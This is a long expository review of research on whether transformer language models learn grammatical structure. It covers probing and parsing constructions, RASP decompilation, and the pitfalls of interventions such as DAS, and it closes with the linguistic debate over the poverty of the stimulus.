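A more convincing test would be to replace the vector at the end of one constituent with the vector from the end of a constituent with a different symbol. If the model uses the stored symbol, its predictions should change to match what the grammar allows after the new symbol. Researchers can calculate the expected predictions exactly for an artificial grammar, but not for English.

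Two further experiments come closer to ordinary language. In one, each of the three lowest symbols stood for a class of words from a vocabulary of 300, much as "noun" stands for many words. After training, words of the same class had similar embeddings, so the model had learned the equivalent of parts of speech. In the other, Allen-Zhu and Li replaced 15% of the words in a sentence's beginning with random ones. A model trained only on correct sentences then produced a grammatical continuation about 30% of the time. Models trained on text with errors reached 60% to 82%, depending on the type of error, when they chose only very probable words. With ordinary sampling, they continued correct beginnings correctly but added further mistakes to faulty ones. They had learned both the grammar and how to tell whether a text follows it. A model of real writing would need both.

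### Adding up the probabilities of all parses

Many English sentences have more than one tree. In "The dog saw the cat with the telescope", either the cat has the telescope or the dog is looking through it. A probabilistic context-free grammar gives each rule a probability, and a tree's probability is the product of the probabilities of its rules. The inside–outside algorithm extends the parsing table to such grammars by replacing true and false with probabilities. For symbol A over words i to j, the inside probability is

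α(A, i, j) = Σ P(A → B C) · α(B, i, k) · α(C, k+1, j)

summed over all pairs of symbols B and C and all split points k. The outside probability β(A, i, j) is the probability of the rest of the sentence with an A in place of those words. Multiplying α by β gives the total probability of all trees in which A covers the span.

Suppose the tree in which the cat has the telescope has probability 0.0001, and the other tree has probability 0.0003. The sentence then has probability 0.0004, and the probability that "the cat with the telescope" is a constituent is 0.0001/0.0004, or 25%.

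Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023), in *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?*, asked whether models like BERT could run this algorithm. They first set the weights of a transformer by hand. Its early layers compute the inside probabilities, one span length per layer, and its later layers compute the outside probabilities. With a separate head for every grammatical symbol, this takes an enormous network. They therefore also designed an approximate version, which keeps only the 20 most frequent phrase symbols and compresses their probabilities so that 15 heads are enough. For a 25-word sentence and a grammar derived from English newspaper text, the sizes are:

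| Transformer | Layers | Heads per layer | Vector dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact construction | 49 | 1,600 | 80,000 |
| Approximate construction | 51 | 15 | 1,275 |
| BERT-base | 12 | 12 | 768 |

The approximation reduced the parser's F1 score on newspaper sentences from 78.8% to 71.3%. F1 combines the share of predicted constituents that are correct with the share of correct constituents that the parser finds. So the number of heads is no longer an obstacle, but the construction still needs about four times as many layers as BERT-base.

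Zhao and colleagues also proved that, on text generated by a probabilistic context-free grammar, the inside–outside algorithm achieves the best possible score at filling in hidden words. Training on this task therefore favors the predictions that inside–outside makes, but any other algorithm that made the same predictions would score just as well.

They then trained BERT-like models on text generated from the English grammar. Its sentences have the form of English but no sensible meaning, so a probe can't use meaning to guess the structure. A linear probe on the best layer of a 12-layer model recovered the trees with an F1 score of 71.3%, compared with 81.6% for the inside–outside algorithm. Probes on the input word vectors scored below 41%. A control task with arbitrary labels for each word suggested that the linear probe was reading the structure from the model's vectors more than learning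 it.

A second set of probes were trained to use the vectors of a span's first and last words to predict the span probability that the inside–outside algorithm computes. The table shows the correlation between predicted and true values on newspaper sentences for probes with one hidden layer. All the models have 12 attention heads per layer.

| Layers in the model | 2-word spans | 5-word spans | 10-word spans |
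|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| 12 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

Zhao and colleagues take the high correlations as evidence that training may lead models to approximate the inside–outside algorithm. But the constructed transformer handles one span length per layer, so it needs at least nine layers to reach ten-word spans. A trained model with three layers does almost as well on those spans as one with twelve. The smaller models must be estimating the probabilities in some other way, perhaps from typical words at the edges of constituents, and the larger ones may be doing the same. The researchers didn't test whether changing the encoded probabilities would change the models' predictions, so it is also unknown whether the models use these probabilities.

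### What transformers can express and what they learn

A hand-built transformer shows that some setting of the weights can perform the task, but not that training will find such a setting. Several results from 2026 clarify this difference.

In *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars*, Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues (2026) constructed transformers that predict which words can come next in sentences from grammars without recursion. The number of layers grows with the depth of the tree rather than the length of the sentence, which can be exponentially larger than the depth. If every path from the root to a word has six steps, the construction uses six transformer blocks followed by 37 layers that process each position separately. Each block identifies the constituents one level higher up, so the network works through the same kind of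 table as a parser.

The construction grows with the number of possible tree shapes, because each block has one attention head for each shape. Each head reads from positions fixed in advance. The construction also requires all rules for the same symbol to have the same length, which the grammars of Allen-Zhu and Li don't. Nandakumar and colleagues acknowledge that their size limits aren't useful for a grammar as varied as that of English newspaper text. They leave open whether training produces circuits like the ones they built.

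For recursive grammars, even the existence of suitable weights depends on the architecture. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, while trees can get deeper without limit. If a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is correct, ordinary transformers cannot recognise every context-free language, where recognising means deciding whether a string is grammatical. Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Context-free Recognition with Transformers*, proved that they can do so with two additions. One is looping, which runs the same layers repeatedly, and the other is padding, which adds blank tokens as working space. For a string of N words, the requirements grow as follows:

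| Type of grammar | Repetitions | Blank tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Any context-free grammar | log N | N⁶ |
| At most one tree per string | (log N)² | N³ |
| At most one tree, and at most one symbol to expand per rule | log N | N² |

The number of repetitions grows slowly because the algorithm cuts the tree near its middle. Removing one constituent at a time from the top would take many steps in a tree like that of "the keys to the cabinet in the office of the director". Cutting in the middle leaves pieces of at most about half the size, so doubling the length of the sentence adds only about one more repetition. But it also requires the algorithm to store entries with holes in them, such as "a noun phrase, provided that words 7 to 11 are a noun phrase", and these entries account for the large amount of space it needs. For 25 words, N⁶ is about 244 million, and N³ is 15,625. A grammar with at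 most one tree per string needs much less space, but English grammar allows some strings to have several trees.

Jerad and colleagues also trained transformers to recognise several languages. The table gives the best accuracy across five random seeds. The padded models used a number of blank tokens proportional to N, far fewer than the general proof requires.

| Language | Ordinary transformer | With looping | With looping and padding |
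|---|---|---|---|
| Some a's, then equally many b's | 90% | 94% | 93% |
| Balanced brackets of one type | 85% | 86% | 86% |
| Balanced brackets of two types | 83% | 84% | 87% |
| Palindromes | 68% | 67% | 72% |
| True logical formulas, operators last | 67% | 75% | 75% |

A model can fail to learn a grammar that is well within its capacity. An ordinary transformer can in principle recognise balanced brackets with any number of types, but the trained one was wrong on 17% of strings with two types. Jerad and colleagues proved that looping alone is enough for the logical formulas, but the looped model got only 75% right. Allen-Zhu and Li's model did well on its seven-level grammars, but this doesn't show that it learned the algorithm used in any of the proofs.

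### Turning a trained model into a program

The studies above start from a known algorithm and look for traces of it in the model. Another approach is to convert the trained model into a program and read the program. *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021) introduced RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. "Select" determines which positions each position reads from, as attention does, and "aggregate" averages the values at those positions. Other operations process each position separately, as an MLP does.

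A RASP-like program can check brackets by giving "(" the value 1 and ")" the value −1, and averaging the values up to each position. For "(())" the averages are 1, 1, 1/3 and 0. The string is balanced because the average never falls below zero and ends at zero. Separate counts for two types of bracket aren't enough, because they would accept "([)]", where each type is balanced but the nesting is wrong.

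*Thinking Like Transformers* also compared hand-written RASP programs with transformers trained on the same tasks. According to *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024), their attention patterns matched to varying degrees, and only partly for string reversal. In *Tracr*, Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) wrote a compiler that converts RASP programs, including one that checks parentheses, into transformer weights. Researchers know exactly what a compiled model computes, so they can use it to test interpretability methods.

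Recovering a program from a transformer's weights is harder. *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023) avoids much of the difficulty by restricting the transformer during training. As *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) explains, each variable has its own part of the residual stream, so it is clear what every component reads and writes. The trained model can be converted directly into Python code. These models performed reasonably well on a set of algorithmic problems compared with ordinary transformers of similar size.

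*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach further with the Discrete Transformer, whose residual stream is a list of single numbers. Each head learns to copy one number from one position, and each small MLP usually combines only two numbers. After training, a search program finds a formula for each MLP. One of the recovered programs computes whether the last two bits of a sequence differ. The heads that mattered on these tasks either read from a fixed distance back or picked the largest or smallest value in a window. A head that always reads from three words back could not reliably find a verb's subject.

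Restricted models can only show what restricted models learn. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, developed a method for small transformers of the ordinary GPT-2 type. It has two steps:

1. Translate the whole model into a program in a RASP dialect. The translation is exact if a linear operation can stand in for the model's normalisation of its vectors. But the program has a separate variable for each path through the network, so its size grows exponentially with the number of layers.
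2. Remove every part whose removal hardly changes the output, and replace the remaining matrices with simple operations such as "read from the previous position" where possible. Huang and colleagues count the result as faithful if it makes the same predictions as the model, at every position that matters, on at least 90% of inputs.

The method often recovered short programs from models that worked on longer inputs than they were trained on. One program found the majority symbol by counting, another copied text using the two-head mechanism that continues "D" with "urs", and others counted brackets up to a limited depth. Decompilation did not succeed on models that failed on longer inputs. Huang and colleagues suggest these models rely on tangled mechanisms that don't correspond to a simple program.

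This pattern fits a conjecture that a transformer generalises to longer inputs if a short RASP program exists for the task. To study such generalisation, *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) adapted RASP to models that read only from left to right. If the conjecture is right, readable programs should be easiest to find where models have learned a general rule. It is less encouraging for grammar because of the limits of C-RASP, a closely related dialect that theorists use to describe which tasks transformers should generalise on. C-RASP can express balanced brackets of one type but, according to Jerad and colleagues, not balanced brackets of two types. With two types, the model must match each closing bracket with the right opening one.

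The 90% threshold would also be too low for syntax. On ordinary text, a program that followed AGREE-RECENT might well match a language model on more than 90% of sentences and still be wrong about the rule. Researchers would have to measure the match separately on sentences with attractors and several levels of embedding.

None of the programs extracted in these studies handles a recursive grammar. The bracket counters come closest, but when depth is limited they only need to track a small number, and they don't build constituents of different kinds. *Exploring Compositional Generalization (in COGS/ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing* (2025) describes a RASP program that translates English sentences into representations of their meaning, but its author wrote it by hand. A direct test would train a small transformer on a grammar in which noun phrases can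 contain noun phrases, with at most three levels of embedding, and then decompile it. If the extracted program used the same operation at each level, running that operation more times should parse a fourth level.

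## Why a successful intervention may not identify the rule

An intervention can switch a model's verb from "is" to "are", as a rule of agreement predicts, even if the model follows some other procedure. This is partly because networks can solve the same task in many ways, and partly because some methods can create the effect they are meant to detect.

### Many ways to match brackets

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, trained small transformers on strings of balanced brackets. The strings had two types of bracket, at most four levels of nesting and fewer than 28 symbols. To close a bracket correctly, the model has to track the type of the most recent unclosed bracket. After "([]", for example, that bracket is "(", so the next closing bracket must be ")".

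The textbook algorithm puts each opening bracket on a stack, removes it when its closing bracket arrives, and reads the type of the bracket now on top. One might expect a transformer to have an attention head that always attends to the top bracket, and earlier studies had found heads like this.

But a head that attends equally to every symbol can do the job too. Suppose that the first layer has worked out the type and depth of each bracket. The second layer can then keep a total for each combination of type and depth, with 1 for an opening bracket and −1 for its partner:

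| Symbol | Round, depth 1 | Square, depth 2 |
|---|---|---|
| ( | 1 | 0 |
| [ | 0 | 1 |
| ] | 0 | −1 |
| Total | 1 | 0 |

The square brackets cancel, leaving only the round one. The deepest total above zero gives the right type, and no attention head has to find the matching bracket.

Wen and colleagues call this cancellation the balance condition. They proved that a two-layer transformer whose first layer passes on only type and depth must satisfy it to predict perfectly on strings of any length. If each matched pair left even a small remainder, the remainders in a string with enough pairs would outweigh the one unmatched bracket that determines the answer. With suitable settings of the other weights, the condition is also sufficient.

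The condition hardly restricts where the heads attend. Models with attention fixed to be uniform reached more than 99% accuracy. Wen and colleagues also trained models with ordinary attention from 40 random starting points and compared their attention patterns on the same string. The average difference between two models was 2.20 with information about word positions and 2.27 without it, compared with 2.85 for completely random patterns. All the models were at least 97% accurate, despite their very different attention patterns. Allen-Zhu and Li's model with fixed attention is a similar case.

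Inspecting a single weight matrix can also be misleading. Wen and colleagues proved that a large random transformer can be pruned to two networks that compute different functions but share any given weight matrix. The result is weaker for interpretability in practice because it shows only that such networks exist, not that training produces them.

Wen and colleagues criticise methods that examine one part of a network in isolation, and they say that their study doesn't contradict work that traces a whole circuit. The trained models did much worse on strings of 400 to 500 symbols, so they had not learned a fully general algorithm. Models closer to the balance condition generalised better, and penalising imbalance during training improved accuracy on long strings. These results support the distinction between the two kinds of work, because the balance condition describes what the parts compute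 together, and it predicted generalisation where the appearance of an attention pattern would not have.

### Several explanations of one network

Even a complete examination of one network may not settle which algorithm it uses. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* applies the statistical concept of identifiability to this problem. An explanation is identifiable if the evidence fits it and no other. Take the function that is true when exactly one of a and b is true. Two formulas give this result:

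- (a or b) and not (a and b)
- (a and not b) or (b and not a)

The formulas agree on all four possible inputs but use different intermediate steps. Intervening on the intermediate values may still not show which formula a network uses. The study trained networks on Boolean functions like this, keeping them small enough to list every candidate explanation and test it by the usual criteria. Incompatible explanations passed, and the problem arose at every stage, from choosing the circuit to interpreting what it computes.

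Researchers who study grammar have an advantage here because they can always write new sentences. For example, "The keys that the guard keeps" would distinguish AGREE-SUBJECT from the simpler rule that also fits the tests of Pythia-1B's agreement circuit. But new sentences can't distinguish two grammars that differ only in how they group the words. That evidence has to come from inside the network, and more than one explanation passed the tests of that kind in the Boolean experiments.

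### Alignments that fit any algorithm

DAS looks for a single direction that behaves like a variable in an algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the search can use any invertible function of the network's vectors instead, then under fairly weak assumptions one can align a network perfectly with any algorithm that solves the same task.

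The main assumptions are that each layer preserves all the information about the input and that, for every possible output, each layer has some vector that leads to it. A powerful enough function can therefore compute the algorithm's variable from the preserved input, even if the network doesn't, and store it in a separate coordinate. After researchers swap that coordinate's value, the inverse function can choose a vector that leads to the required output.

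Sutter and colleagues tested this on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". Their algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person mentioned. With a flexible function, the alignment scored 100% in untrained Pythia models with random weights. Pythia-410M begins to learn the task at about step 3,000 of training, but the most powerful function gave a nearly perfect alignment at every step, including step 0, before training.

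The studies of syntax use single directions, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. In Pythia-410M, linear maps came close to a perfect alignment only at the end of training, and their scores followed the model's real performance more closely than those of nonlinear maps. But a model may not store every grammatical variable linearly, and a linear search would miss any stored in another way. Sutter and colleagues say their results seem to favour linear maps, but they cannot formally justify the preference. They also found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even linear maps may learn part of the task.

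Testing on new words is a better defence. The flexible alignment failed when the test sentences contained names absent from training. The theorem guarantees that a perfect function exists, but not that researchers can use limited data to learn one that works on other sentences.

### Directions that the model does not use

A single direction can also produce an effect that the model itself doesn't. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain how. Imagine a vector with just two numbers, x and y:

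- x differs between the two sentences, but no later component reads it.
- y would change the verb, but it is the same in both sentences.

Neither number explains why the model chooses different verbs. If the base vector is (0, 0), the source vector is (4, 0), and the direction lies halfway between the two axes, patching along this direction changes the base to (2, 2). This raises y from 0 to 2, so the verb changes. Copying the whole source vector would have left y at 0 and the verb unchanged. Patching along the direction turns the difference in x into a change in y, activating what Makelov and colleagues call a dormant pathway.

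They found a case like this with DAS on the task with two names. The direction seemed to encode the position of a name, but it was in an MLP that contributes very little to the known circuit. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) point out in *Whose Effect Is It?* that patching the direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, while patching the whole MLP changed it by only 8%.

Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in almost every MLP between two components that pass a feature along the residual stream. An MLP has more neurons than outputs, so its activations can vary in many directions, like x in the example, without affecting its output. They consider the residual stream less prone to the illusion. They used DAS to find a direction there for the position of the name, and further experiments confirmed its role in the circuit. This is somewhat reassuring, because most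 DAS studies of syntax used the residual stream or the output of an attention head.

Wu and colleagues, who include several developers of DAS, replied in 2024. According to Tanyel and Ayvaz, Wu's group argues that such effects can still be meaningful and that well-supported cases would be "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion". Both sides could be right about different questions. A dormant pathway may reveal something about what a network can do, but it plays no part in how the model chooses "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", which is what a claim about the model's grammar describes.

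Tanyel and Ayvaz measured how common the problem is by comparing DAS with patching the whole vector at the same place. Whole-vector patching requires no training, so it can only transfer what the network itself computed. They compared the two methods on 78 tasks in six small models, including agreement, filler–gap dependencies and polarity items. DAS had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of the 18,221 places they tested, and at 94% to 97% of the places in the syntactic tasks.

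Part of a vector can have more effect than the whole when the rest of the vector counteracts it. In the example above, the difference between source and base is (4, 0), which is the sum of (2, 2) and (2, −2). The first part raises y and the second lowers it again. Patching the direction transfers only the first part. DAS finds such directions because it is trained to make the source's continuation as likely as possible. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained it to match the effect of the whole vector instead, most of the excess effect disappeared.

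At 4,300 places, patching the whole vector had no significant positive effect, but DAS changed the output. Most of these effects were small. About three quarters of their total disappeared when the researchers kept all later attention weights fixed, so DAS worked there mainly by making attention heads give more weight to a word. This matters for syntax, where much depends on which word an attention head selects.

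The results also change how to read *CausalGym*'s ranking of methods. DAS scored a median of two to three times as high as whole-vector patching. In addition, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the benchmark's released code swaps the base and source positions, which affects 19 of the 29 tasks. With the error corrected, linear probes and difference in means scored close to whole-vector patching on those tasks. DAS still scored higher, but its training objective largely explains the gap.

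Other experiments support some DAS results, so these problems don't show that DAS generally finds the wrong location. The path that *CausalGym* found for polarity items in Pythia-1B also appeared with whole-vector patching. Yao and colleagues ablated everything in the agreement head L13 H7 except the direction that DAS found, and the result is good evidence that the model normally uses that direction.

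### DAS and activation patching on new sentences

Kumon and Yanaka compared DAS with activation patching on filler–gap dependencies in Pythia-1B. They trained DAS on sentences from one template per construction. They then tested both methods on sentences with the same template and vocabulary, and on sentences with a new template and no words in common with the training set. Activation patching gave a similar pattern of scores across layers on both test sets. DAS did not generalise to the second, and the researchers conclude that the direction it learned had probably fitted features of the training sentences. Changing the learning rate or training length made little difference.

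The methods gave different results even on familiar words. For the outputs of whole attention layers, DAS scored lower than patching, especially in the early and middle layers. Someone who relied on DAS alone would therefore have attributed a larger role to later layers. Applying DAS to individual heads gave results closer to those from patching.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to DAS, because activation patching has nothing to generalise. It copies new activations from each source sentence, which also carry any other differences between the sentences, while DAS has to reuse the same direction. The training set had only 200 examples per construction, and a more varied one might have produced a better direction. The second test set changed both the vocabulary and the template, so it isn't clear which change caused the failure. Still, a direction that works only for familiar words and sentence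 patterns is poor evidence of a movement rule, which would apply to unfamiliar ones too.

### Neurons with more than one function

A network can represent more features than it has neurons, which researchers call superposition. The features then have to share neurons. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* gives the example of a neuron that responds both to plural nouns and to comments in Python code.

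To see how this works, suppose that two neurons have to represent three features. They can do so with three directions 120 degrees apart:

- plural noun: (1, 0)
- code comment: (−0.5, 0.87)
- question: (−0.5, −0.87)

A later component reads a feature by taking the dot product of the vector with that feature's direction. When only "plural noun" is active, this gives 1 for "plural noun" and −0.5 for each of the others, and the network can ignore negative values. This works well as long as the features rarely occur together, because if "plural noun" and "code comment" are both active, each reads as only 0.5.

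The first neuron is therefore involved in all three features. Setting it to zero removes the plural signal, but also reduces the reading for a code comment from 1 to 0.75. This second effect would not appear in an agreement experiment that used only sentences about keys and cabinets, so the neuron would look like a pure plural detector. In a search for units shared between two tasks, it might count as a shared mechanism even though the tasks use it for different features.

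Researchers usually use sparse autoencoders to try to separate the overlapping features. But the features an autoencoder learns may not be the ones the model uses. The survey notes that autoencoders don't consistently outperform simpler methods on practical tasks, and that researchers still have to show that changing a feature changes the model's grammar. It also helps to record a neuron's activity on varied text, as Boguraev and Mahowald did for "and" with excerpts from Project Gutenberg.

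### Components that compensate for a loss

Ablation has the opposite weakness and can make an important component look unimportant. Makelov and colleagues cite a 2023 study by McGrath and colleagues, which found that some later components become active only when researchers remove an earlier one.

Suppose the agreement gap is 4 and head A supplies 3 of it. Head B normally contributes nothing, but adds 2 when A is missing. Ablating A then lowers the gap only from 4 to 3, which gives a necessity of 25% for a head that normally supplies 75% of the gap. Researchers can correct for this by keeping B at its normal activation while ablating A. The gap then falls to 1, and the necessity is 75%.

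The same technique could help with GPT-2 Medium, where circuit probing suggested that several blocks carry the subject's number redundantly. If the other blocks always carry it, keeping them at their normal activations should preserve agreement when one block is ablated, and a full description of the agreement mechanism has to include all the blocks. If they only compensate after the ablation, agreement should get much worse, and the description can treat them as backups.

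### Narrow templates and small models

Most of the evidence about syntactic mechanisms comes from sentences generated from templates. Templates make it easy to build matched pairs, but the pairs can differ in more than the grammar. In *CausalGym*'s agreement tasks, for example, the subject may change from "minister" to "senators", so the noun changes along with its number. Tanyel and Ayvaz made pairs in which only the number changes and got nearly the same DAS results. Changing only the noun had no effect on average. This rules out the change of noun as an explanation, but they acknowledge that their pairs can't separate grammatical number from the plural form of the word.

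Kumon and Yanaka used a large vocabulary but only two templates for each construction, and their check on natural text consisted of 20 sentences. They also studied only English. Languages with a different word order may need different processing, and a model may handle a language differently if it saw little of that language in training.

The models studied are small compared with the leading commercial systems. Kumon and Yanaka's largest were Pythia-6.9B and Gemma 3 12B, and the most detailed descriptions of syntactic mechanisms are of Pythia-1B. Within this range, size made little difference to the shared filler–gap mechanism. Pythia-6.9B has wider vectors than Pythia-2.8B but the same number of layers, and the two showed similar patterns. Models with more layers tended to process the dependency earlier.

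Extrapolating from there to larger models is risky. A larger model could have learned a more general rule, or it could spread the same work over more components, as Finlayson and colleagues found for agreement in GPT-2. Tanyel and Ayvaz included a model with 32 billion parameters, but they measured the effects of DAS and did not trace a circuit. Their results suggest the problem with DAS gets worse with size. Within each family of models, the largest effect one direction could have, relative to the real effect of changing the sentence, grew by 24% to 41% from the smallest model to the largest.

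Circuit tracing is possible in commercial models. The survey describes Anthropic's work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which found that the model processes different languages through some shared pathways and some language-specific ones. This result concerns multilingual processing in general and doesn't establish how the model finds the subject of a verb or the filler for a gap.

### Checks that narrow the possibilities

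Researchers can rule out many of these errors, but they need several checks to do so:

| Check | Error it can expose | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Control task with arbitrary continuations | The method can produce any output it is trained on | Whether the model uses this particular place |
| Random labels | Units overlap by chance | Whether the units affect the model's choice |
| Untrained network | The effect doesn't depend on what the model learned | How much of the effect the trained model produces by itself |
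| Patching the whole vector | A direction has more effect than the network's own computation | Which property of the sentence the vector carries |
| New words and constructions | The mechanism works only for familiar sentences | Rules that agree on all the sentences tested |
| Linear maps only | The map does the computing | Variables that the model stores non-linearly |

Whole-vector patching takes little compute and would improve most studies that use DAS. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the ratio between the effects of DAS and whole-vector patching, and not treating a ratio above 1 as stronger evidence. If patching the whole vector at some location has no effect, a successful DAS direction there doesn't show that the model uses that direction. By *CausalGym*'s measure of selectivity, DAS was no better than whole-vector patching on the median task in any model larger than 31 million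 parameters.

Held-out tests are most useful when they differ a lot from the original experiment. Kumon and Yanaka amplified the filler–gap heads of a one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model and tested it on HANS, a benchmark about inferences between sentences. Many of its items contain misleading similarities in wording. For example, "The judge near the guard slept" doesn't imply "The guard slept", although the second sentence appears word for word in the first. Multiplying the heads' activations by 1.5 raised accuracy from 52.3% to 54.9%. The gain is small, and guessing would give 50%, but the task has little in common with the templates.

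Linguistic theory can supply more specific predictions. In *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Salhan and Voudouris propose allowing only alignments consistent with a known linguistic rule. One of their examples is a Turkish sound rule that changes "n" to "ŋ", the last sound in "sing", before "g", so "sen" plus "ge" becomes "seŋge" while "sende" stays the same. If a model has an internal feature for this rule, switching that feature off should produce "senge", and switching it on where it doesn't belong should produce "seŋde". Both forms are wrong, so a model is unlikely to produce them just because they are common. The paper doesn't report results from a model.

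The same approach could separate grammatical number from the plural ending in English. "News" ends in "s" but is singular, while "people" is plural without an "s". Researchers could learn a direction from pairs like "key" and "keys", then use it to patch from "The people near the doctor" into "The news near the doctor". The model should switch from "is" to "are" if the direction encodes number, and keep "is" if it encodes the ending.

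## Whether the mechanisms found count as grammatical rules

A mechanism could pass all of these checks and still not look much like a rule of generative grammar. Filler–gap directions work better when the fillers match in animacy, rare constructions seem to depend on frequent ones, and Pythia-1B has no single mechanism for licensing polarity items. One response is that language models have something other than a grammar. Futrell and Mahowald (2026) instead suggest in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* that human grammar may itself be graded and shaped by use.

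The dispute mixes claims about models with claims about people. Patching Pythia-1B provides evidence about that model, but it bears on human grammar only under a further assumption, for instance that people and networks would learn the same things from the same sentences.

### Competence and performance

Generative linguists distinguish competence, the rules a speaker knows, from performance, the use of those rules in speaking and understanding, including slips. Katzir (2026) compares competence to a computer program. Linguists try to work out the program and then the computer that runs it, including the programming language and learning algorithm that all humans are born with. This inborn part is called Universal Grammar.

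A categorical grammar separates grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, whereas a language model learns how likely sentences are. In *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir give "splat" as a grammatical but unlikely way to finish "John would like to eat a freshly made", and "is" as a likely but ungrammatical continuation of "The keys to the cabinet". People also make the second mistake, but less often when they have more time, so Lan and colleagues count it as a performance error. When a model makes it, they attribute it to faulty knowledge, because the model is not under time pressure.

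Millière thinks models may have a rough counterpart to the distinction between competence and performance. If two circuits compete, a model could compute the subject's number correctly and still choose the wrong verb. He also warns against a double standard that excuses people's errors but counts every model error against the model. Futrell and Mahowald report that, on one set of agreement sentences, people produced the right verb 85% of the time, while GPT-2 preferred it for every plural subject and 79% of the singular ones.

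Interventions could show whether a model's agreement error is a slip or faulty knowledge. Pythia-1B sometimes assigns a higher probability to "are" than to "is" after a beginning like "The guard near the doctors". Researchers could check whether the agreement head L13 H7 outputs a singular or plural signal in those sentences. If the signal is singular and later components override it, the error resembles a slip. If the signal is plural, the model has taken the number from the wrong noun, and the error can fairly be called "faulty knowledge".

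### Models as detectors of syntax

The mathematician Matilde Marcolli, who works with Chomsky and Robert Berwick on the algebra of Merge, accepts that models contain traces of syntax but denies that they are a theory of it. Marcolli (2024), in *Generative Linguistics versus Generative AI*, uses the example of Linear A, an undeciphered script from ancient Crete. She argues that training a model on all 772 known texts to predict the next sign would not help anyone understand the language better.

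She compares language models to particle detectors, which record traces of events that physicists need quantum field theory to interpret. In the same way, sentence structure leaves a blurred image in text, and training partly recovers that structure. She makes this precise for attention, where A(h, w) is the attention from the head word h of a phrase to another word w. A relation, such as the one between a verb and its object, is exactly "attention-detectable" if, for some choice of query and key matrices, the w with the highest A(h, w) always stands in that relation to h. It is approximately detectable if this holds for nearly all of a large sample. Clark and colleagues' accuracy figures for BERT's attention heads measure something very similar.

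Detecting relations in a finished tree is easier than building the tree with Merge. Marcolli asks the harder question of whether anyone can identify a circuit that performs Merge. Such a circuit would be strong evidence that a transformer can learn Merge from text. Failing to find one would be only weak evidence against Merge in people, because she expects a model to contain only an imperfect image of it.

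That makes the position hard to test with models, but not impossible. Physicists also use detectors to find out where their theories are wrong. Suppose that many different models treated "the moose ate" rather than "ate my pumpkin" as a unit in "The moose ate my pumpkin", and used this grouping to choose later words. A linguist who regards models as detectors would then have to explain why the models detected the wrong constituents.

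### Parasitic gaps and the poverty of the stimulus

According to the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, children come to know things about their language that the sentences they hear don't seem to justify, so they must be born with a bias towards the right grammar. It has always been difficult to say what a learner without that bias could learn from the same sentences. Lan and colleagues use language models as stand-ins for such a learner. They were responding to Wilcox, Futrell and Levy, who had argued that networks learn filler–gap dependencies and islands from text and that children therefore need no special bias to learn them.

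The new tests use sentences in which a second gap rescues a gap inside an island:

- Parasitic gap: "I know who John's talking to __ is going to annoy __ soon."
- Across-the-board movement: "I know who John met __ recently and is going to annoy __ soon."

Both become ungrammatical if "you" fills the second gap, as in "is going to annoy you soon". The researchers measured the preference for a gap as

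Δ = S("you") − S("soon")

where S is surprisal after "annoy". A model passes if Δ is positive. They built 8,064 sets of sentences for parasitic gaps and 6,624 for across-the-board movement, and tested seven models. The smallest training corpus was 8.6 million tokens of speech to children, or about 10 months of a child's experience. The largest, for GPT-J, was 402 billion tokens, or more than 36,000 years.

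Most models preferred the ungrammatical version. GPT-3 got 40.9% of parasitic-gap sentences and 71.6% of across-the-board sentences right. No other model got more than 18.1% of the first or 30.1% of the second right.

A model might fail the first test only because "annoy you" is a common phrase, so the researchers added an easier test. It compares Δ after "who" with Δ in a sentence without a filler, such as "I know that John's talking to Mary is going to annoy you soon". Suppose that after "who" the surprisal is 4 for "you" and 6 for "soon". Then Δ is 4 − 6 = −2, and the model fails the first test. If the values without a filler are 4 and 9, Δ is −5. The filler has made a gap less surprising, so the model passes the second test. GPT-3 and GPT-J did well on the second test, but GPT-2 scored below 80%, and the models trained on realistic amounts of text scored much lower.

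The networks could simply be poor learners, in which case their failure says nothing about the text. To find out, Lan and colleagues retrained a Wikipedia transformer after adding 200 sentences generated from templates:

| Construction | Test | Wikipedia only | With added sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parasitic gaps | Δ is positive | 1.3% | 5.3% |
| Parasitic gaps | Δ is higher with a filler | 14.4% | 65.5% |
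| Across-the-board | Δ is positive | 13.7% | 35.8% |
| Across-the-board | Δ is higher with a filler | 56.7% | 97.2% |

The same network did better with richer data, so they tentatively conclude that the original text was too poor and that children must bring something to the task. The result comes from a single random seed, and the added sentences share much of their wording with the test sentences. It also partly weakens their argument, because a network with no built-in grammar improved with only two hundred added sentences, very few beside 90 million tokens of Wikipedia. It therefore matters how often children hear such sentences.

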